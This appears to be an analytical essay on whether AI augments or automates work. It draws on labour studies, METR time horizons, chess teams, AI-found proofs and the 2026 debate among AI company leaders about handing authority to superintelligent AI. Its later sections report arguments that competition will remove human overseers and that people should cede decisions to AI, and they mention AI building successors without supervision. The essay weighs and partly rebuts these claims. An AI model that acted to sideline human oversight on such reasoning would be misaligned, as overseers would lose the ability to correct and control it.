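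This scale can rank conversations in the opposite order from the labels. Translating a document is directive, so it counts as automation, but it scores low on autonomy because the text leaves Claude little to decide. Somebody who designs a game with Claude over thirty rounds is augmenting by the labels, although Claude may make most of the choices. (The scale also differs from the ten levels of automation, which depend largely on whether the machine needs consent.)

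### The billing change with labels

Anthropic's labels describe the form of a conversation, whereas Engelbart defined augmentation by what a person becomes able to understand and solve. The case of the programmer who has to charge new customers by the day shows how much the two can differ. The chat version needs two rows because people use the same assistant in such different ways.

| How the programmer makes the change | Likely label | Possible effect on the programmer |
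|---|---|---|
| Types the code | None, as there is no conversation | Practises reading and writing billing code |
| Accepts the editor's completions | Automation, if each completion counts as a request | Saves some typing |
| Asks a chat assistant how refunds work | Augmentation | Learns the refund rule and spots a mistake in the plan |
| Pastes in the assistant's draft unread | Automation | Learns nothing |
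| Gives an agent the edit and works out what a customer who joins on the 31st should pay | Automation | Understands the hardest part better |

The last two rows have the same label but opposite effects. People can also learn very little from conversations labelled as augmentation. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the four programmers who relied on the assistant to find or check for errors did worst on the quiz, yet Anthropic might well classify such conversations as validation, a type of augmentation.

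Counting turns has the same weakness. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the tasks of the lowest-paid, and took this as a sign that AI augments labour in higher-paid work more than it displaces it. More turns do show that a person was still taking part, but that person could equally have understood the problem or have kept asking for another version because they didn't.

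Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the survey to the records of about 9,700 people. Sixty-eight per cent said they learned more with AI, and those who automated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. This is mild evidence against the idea that delegation stops people learning, but Anthropic accepts that people can lose skills while feeling that they are learning.

### From one function to a whole firm

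The label also depends on how much of the work one looks at, as it did for the airliner crews of 1980, and more than one label can be accurate at once. If the agent writes the billing code, that function is automated. The programmer still has the task of getting the bills right and may now do it better than before, which is augmentation. At the level of jobs, two programmers may now finish what used to take three, and their manager may leave the next vacancy unfilled.

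Automating some of a job's tasks can also raise or lower the skill that the rest of the job requires. Anthropic estimated what would be left of various occupations without the tasks it sees Claude doing. Travel agents would need less skill, because they would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts, so their work would need more skill on average. These estimates are hypothetical, since travel agents who use Claude to plan a trip may still do some of the planning themselves.

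The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski made the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), in response to business books that advised companies to prefer augmentation to automation. They called the relationship between the two a paradox, which management theorists use to mean two demands that conflict but that an organisation has to meet together.

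They argued that a company can't choose only automation or only augmentation for long. Automating a task creates new work, such as specifying the task and checking the results, and people may want a machine's help with that work. People who work closely with a machine on a task may also learn enough about it to automate it. A company that only automates may lose the expertise it needs when conditions change, while one that only augments has to keep people involved in work that doesn't need them.

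Part of the paradox comes from how Raisch and Krakowski define their terms. They use "automation" for a machine taking over a task and "augmentation" for a person and machine doing it together, so a single task can't be both at once. If automation is instead about the function and augmentation about the person, that conflict disappears. Their point about neighbouring tasks holds under either set of definitions, and it gives managers a reason to look beyond the task they are automating.

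Anthropic's workforce illustrates the difference between looking at the worker and looking at the firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that code per person and sales per salesperson rose as employees adopted AI tools. Over the same period, junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their week.

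In the June survey, 10 per cent of Claude users thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. More than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 per cent.

### Tasks, new tasks and the Turing Trap

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, treats production as a range of tasks, each of which a firm assigns to people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because people lose those tasks. The productivity effect raises it because products get cheaper, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still don't do.

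New tasks, such as checking an agent's code, can also bring people back into work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They estimated that in the United States new tasks roughly made up for displacement from 1947 to 1987, but not in the following three decades. They worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but save very little money. One example is a telephone menu that replaces a receptionist and annoys callers. Workers may therefore gain more from excellent automation than from mediocre automation.

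Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models jobs as sets of tasks. In a nurse's job, for example, AI leaves some tasks unchanged, augments or automates others, and creates new ones. If AI raises economic growth to at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment in the model stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than any on record, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. These results depend on assumptions about what AI will be able to do, which users can replace with their own.

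Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks that the choice between automation and augmentation also affects who holds power. His argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that imitates workers can replace them, so they lose bargaining power.
2. A machine that helps workers do new things leaves them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains.
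3. Researchers, managers and lawmakers all have reasons to favour imitation. It is a famous scientific goal, replacing one step of a process is easier than redesigning the whole process, and American tax law treats income from capital more gently than wages.
4. Society will therefore get more imitation than is good for it, and people who have lost their economic power will lack the political power to change course.

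Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation has more to offer than automation. If an inventor had automated all the work people did in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free pottery but no modern medicine.

The second step is the weakest, because it treats workers as a single group. Satellite navigation gives a newcomer the ability to drive a taxi in a strange city, which makes that person more employable. It also makes an experienced driver easier to replace, because knowing the streets is worth less. Augmented workers may also become so productive that an employer needs fewer of them, depending on how much more customers will buy.

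### Twice the output per programmer

Suppose ten programmers each finish ten code changes a month, and an AI agent then lets each finish twenty. Assume that wages are the only cost and stay the same, and that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price of a change halves.

Employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, halving the price multiplies demand by 2^ε. Each programmer does twice as much, so the number of programmers is multiplied by 2^ε ÷ 2.

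| Elasticity (ε) | Changes sold per month | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 7 |
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 14 |

Every programmer who stays is twice as productive and may also understand billing better. When ε is 0.5, three of the ten are no longer needed, whether the agent does half of the changes alone or helps with all of them. Calling it augmentation therefore would not save those three jobs. The distinction could still affect which three programmers go, since an agent that does only the simple changes will mostly replace whoever used to do them.

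### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for such effects in American payroll records. The latest version, from August 2026, follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups.

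Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

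Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared automation with augmentation using the Economic Index's labels. They scored each occupation on how automated its conversations with Claude were, how augmentative they were, and how much people used Claude overall. They then estimated how each score related to employment, holding the other two constant. The figures are differences in employment growth, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

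| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The two losses for workers under 31 are statistically clear, as is the gain from augmentation for people in their forties. The gain for the oldest group is borderline. Augmentation made no detectable difference for the youngest workers. With labels from later Index reports, their loss from automation is 8.4 points and their figure for augmentation is −1.0, again too small to distinguish from zero. Young workers did badly in occupations where people mostly delegate to Claude, but they didn't clearly gain where people collaborate with it.

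Across hundreds of occupations, Anthropic's labels correlate with who gets hired, which is the best evidence that the labels are useful. They are little help in telling whether a particular programmer learned the refund rule. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer further comparisons to support one possible reason for the correlation, which is that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach. Most of what a beginner knows is of this kind. AI may do more to complement knowledge people gain through practice.

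Earlier versions of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues called the second kind of use "augmentative". They now call it "complementary", because economists already use "labour-augmenting" for technology that multiplies the amount of work each person can do. The agent that doubles the programmers' output is labour-augmenting in this sense, even when it puts three of them out of work.

### Whether AI is the cause

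Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) lists rising interest rates (favoured by economists at Google), overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson told the magazine that "whatever it is, it's not going away."

The payroll data are evidence against some of these explanations. Without adjustment, young workers' employment grew 17.9 points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the gap at 17.8 points, and adjusting for remote work leaves it at 15.2. Leaving out technology firms changes little. Measuring exposure from conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot instead of Anthropic's data gives a similar result.

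Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only borderline significant. When they adjust for interest rates, education and remote work together, it is 8 points and could be due to chance. They reply that education may be the route by which AI affects jobs, because AI is good at what universities teach. In that case, adjusting for it removes part of the effect they want to measure. The data can't settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates.

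Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. They rose about 13 points relative to others early in the pandemic and have since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the rise, but the other 17 took young workers in these occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. If the fall had been only a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022.

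ADP's clients may not be typical, which is the most serious doubt about the payroll findings. In a large national survey, young workers' employment grew only 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points for the same years. The survey ends before much of the later widening, but the payroll gap was already large by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

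Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used another national survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The result was the same when they compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is good evidence against a general crisis for graduates. It is still compatible with the payroll findings, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and manages a shop instead is not unemployed.

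French data show a similar pattern to the payroll records. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms would be expected to, and fewer contracts are ending. If employers adjust by leaving vacancies unfilled, they harm people they would otherwise have hired, and also the profession if it trains fewer beginners.

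That also limits what users can tell researchers about AI's effect on jobs. For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 firms that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Everyone in such interviews, and nearly everyone whose work appears in a firm's conversations with Claude, already has a job there. Neither source includes applicants whom the firm would have hired in 2022 but now turns down.

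## Whether augmentation lasts as machines improve

Licklider expected people and computers to be partners only for an interim, and couldn't estimate how long it would last. Others have since turned that concession into an argument that augmentation is a passing stage:

1. Machines come to match people at more and more parts of a task.
2. The steps that people still do then mostly add delay and error.
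3. Organisations that remove those steps beat organisations that keep them.
4. So partnership gives way to automation.

The first premise is the easiest to quantify. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Margondai and colleagues, relying on older figures, had put the doubling time at seven months. At the newer rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the older one.

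METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a machine that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier METR data in which the horizon for 80 per cent reliability was about a quarter as long as the one for 50 per cent. They also list abilities in which people kept a clear lead, such as learning from few examples and working with their hands (robots completed 12 per cent of real household tasks), but add that people's advantages have been shrinking.

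### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case for the other premises. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 suggestion that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows it to a person, while an agent also takes the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. On the ten levels of automation, a tool never goes above level 4.

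Gwern argues on economic grounds that people mostly want results, and accept advice only when they can't get the result directly. A driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are a poor substitute. Relying on a person to carry out the advice also slows the process down. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up only part of a process limits how much faster the whole can get. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading program's decisions, improving the program can't make those decisions more than twice as fast.

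Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to change a billing program, and a programmer takes 50 minutes to specify and review the change. Removing the programmer would cut the total from 60 minutes to 10, making the work six times faster. If the agent then becomes ten times faster, the pair still needs 51 minutes but the agent alone needs one, so removing the programmer would make the work 51 times faster. As the machine improves, an employer gains more by leaving the person out, unless the person was catching expensive mistakes, and a more accurate machine makes fewer of those.

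Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think and what to try next will learn more than one that gets a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when not to act.

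This second argument is a weaker objection to augmentation than the first, because how a system learned doesn't determine whether it acts or only advises. A hospital could use a system that learned by acting in simulations and still let it only advise doctors. Gwern's case therefore rests mainly on speed and cost. He grants that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

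### What a person's hour is worth

Economists have long argued that a worse producer still has useful work to do alongside a better one. Under the principle of comparative advantage, both gain if each concentrates on the work where it gives up the least other output, even if one is better at everything.

Suppose every code change needs writing and reviewing. In an hour, an agent can write 20 changes or review 10, while a person can write one or review two. The agent alone completes about 6.7 changes an hour. If the person does two of the reviews, the agent and the person together complete eight.

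So the person can still do useful work, but an hour of it adds only 1.3 changes, which the agent could produce by itself in 12 more minutes. If an hour of the agent costs £10, no employer should pay more than £2 for an hour of the person's time. If computer chips were so scarce that the agent cost £200 an hour, the person's hour would be worth £40. Comparative advantage therefore protects human work only while machine time is expensive. The example also assumes that the person reviews as well as the agent does and that handing work back and forth takes no time.

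### Chess teams

Chess is the standard example of a person with a machine beating either alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer. Freestyle tournaments later let any mixture of people and programs enter. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the win to their skill at working with the machines.

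Gwern describes how people then contributed less and less. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the game to several programs but still added a good deal by choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, that a program could exploit. People now mainly prepare the opening moves.

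The year 2007 is one writer's estimate. Dating the change properly would have required entering the same programs many times, with and without their human partners. Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, can't be used to date the change either, because nearly all games between top players now end in draws. A person might still occasionally find a better move than the program, but it doesn't change the result if the opponent's program can hold the draw anyway. The human contribution became too small to show in the results, though it may not have fallen to zero.

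Chess supports the first two premises and suggests that the useful period of partnership can be as short as ten years. But chess is close to the most favourable case for the argument, because the rules define the goal, everybody agrees who won, and a program can practise against itself as many times as needed.

Somebody has to decide what a company wants before its billing can have rules. People can supply such goals, as Licklider wanted them to, even when machines are better at reaching them. But stating a goal may take two minutes, and someone who states it and leaves is more a customer than a partner. The argument that augmentation will last is much stronger where people find out what they want by doing the work. For example, a programmer writing billing software might discover along the way how the company should charge customers who cancel and come back.

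People also still play chess, and they study with programs that would beat them every time. This kind of augmentation has outlasted the usefulness of human-machine teams in competition, because a student can learn from a program without improving its play.

### Mathematics with and without people

Mathematics and theoretical computer science reached a similar point in 2026, at least for solving problems already stated. One famous problem, 3-SAT, is to determine whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of values to be chosen. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that assumption. According to its statement of origin, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", in 14 million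 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a result from a closer partnership, in which human experts guided its AI agents. Within weeks, the agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption. One is a way around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking many keys at once. Only running the same agents on the same problem without guidance could show whether the experts were essential. People plausibly matter more in this field, because someone has to judge which weaknesses are worth finding, whereas 3-SAT comes with an exact question and a computer can check the answer.

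A result that Anthropic published in August 2026 falls between these cases. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. Claude's early output cast doubt on its own finding, and Claude reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". If encouragement was all that people added at that stage, a short script could fill that role.

These cases differ in problem, model and method, so comparing them can't show how much human help adds. The 3-SAT result does show that a first-rate discovery no longer requires human help.

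### Solved before anyone understands

Anthropic posted the 3-SAT paper on the site Hexagon, where a label gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". This raises the question of whether a proof that nobody fully understands augments anyone.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an extreme case. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote it the day after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. As far as Aaronson could tell, people understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper containing the proof "impossible to read" without AI help, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to piece together claims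 scattered through it.

A proof that no one has read can provide better solutions without better comprehension, the two gains in Engelbart's definition of augmentation. It helps people who only need to know that the conjecture is true, since results that depended on it now stand. Engelbart's wording allows for this, because he asked for comprehension that suits a person's needs. But the proof has not yet helped anyone who wanted to know why the conjecture is true, and Engelbart mostly had such people in mind.

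A result stated on its own can also mislead readers, who might conclude that computers can now solve large 3-SAT problems quickly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined a similar algorithm that OpenAI's model had found and used its parameters to work out when it starts to save time. Even the better version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper doesn't give this number, which anyone deciding what to do about the discovery needs.

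People did come to understand the Unique Games proof. Within about a month, Moshkovitz had studied it with GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. Aaronson reports that Moshkovitz gave two well-received whiteboard talks and probably understood the proof as well as anyone.

Experts caught up faster with a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. It implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions by reading exponentially less data than an ordinary computer. The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) and credited its own research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model. A day later, Blanc, Docter and colleagues published a guide to it, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). The four theorists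 had seen the proof in advance. Using Anthropic's public models, they reorganised it into four steps, related each to earlier work, and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the main ideas clearer. Aaronson could then explain in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) what the theorem rules out and that it doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

AI found these proofs and then helped people understand them, and the second job is augmentation by any definition. It also reveals a gap in the passing-stage argument, in which the person is a step on the way to a result. If the result someone wants is their own understanding, a process that leaves them out can't produce it. Some people do want this. In a passage Willison quotes, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote "What a joy it is" to learn that his conjecture had a nice solution, after Claude solved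 a problem he had been working on for weeks.

People may not be able to understand everything that machines prove. Moshkovitz and her colleagues needed weeks to understand one of 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the November proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for a computer to check. Someone who read a line a second, eight hours a day, would finish in about 20 months. The ideas are probably far shorter than the code, which spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. But somebody has to extract them, and an employer who needs only the theorem has little reason to pay for that.

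### Authors who have to answer questions

Institutions can insist on a human role even when competition doesn't reward one. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has done so for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* states the committee's concern that AI lets people write papers solving important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result or suggest where to go next. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, and STOC lists 1,665.

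STOC allows authors to use AI, but it requires all of them to be human and holds them responsible for the paper. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for evidence of the authors' own understanding and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The talk is the important part because responsibility alone can be a formality. Gwern saw signs that the pace of operations was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps. Putting a person's name on a form keeps them in the process but doesn't make them more capable. A talk at least tests whether the author understands the work, although they could presumably rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

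Such rules also work only where everyone has to follow them. A mathematician who wants to publish at STOC must comply, but a trading firm that keeps its human overseers will lose money if its rivals have none. Accountability is therefore a good objection to the claim that competition always removes people, but it applies only where someone can enforce the rules.

### Whether people will hand over decisions, and whether they should

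In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees there believe humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer.

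Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often spoken for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), reports his argument that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, just as it shouldn't accept an autocrat who decides faster. Amodei said the coverage conflated an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as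 driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some tasks too, for instance if AI were building its own successors without adequate supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

The remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his reply if he meant tasks like driving. A 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the reply. In it, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding, though he offered this as one possibility and said the judgement could derive from human values. The distinction is sound, but some cases fall on both sides of it. An AI that decides which patients get the last hospital beds is completing a task and also exercising authority over the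 patients.

Rival executives objected to any "handover" of society, as Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it. Amodei answered that competitors, whom he did not name, talk about human control while building much the same products. All these companies have products to sell, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do.

Much of the debate mixes a forecast with a recommendation. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, separates the two. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he describes a widespread belief in the industry that machines will end up running companies and governments. He thinks people share this belief because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it would be good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large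 laboratory and holds this view. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no alternative.

Ball rejects the forecast as well as the outcome. He points out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now, given what AI can do. This is fair evidence that capable AI displaces workers more slowly than they assumed, but it doesn't show that displacement will never happen. Ball concedes that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to beat companies run by people.

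Gwern's argument is a forecast of which systems will win, and it gives no reason to welcome that result. The case for handing life-critical decisions to machines needs a further premise, that the quality of the outcome matters more than who decides. Many people would accept this premise for braking a car but reject it for setting taxes, where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

Someone can also believe the forecast and want to prevent it. If competition pushes people out, an agreement that binds all the competitors would reduce the pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company wants laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards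 in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement faces the same pressure that Gwern describes, because a laboratory that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat first.
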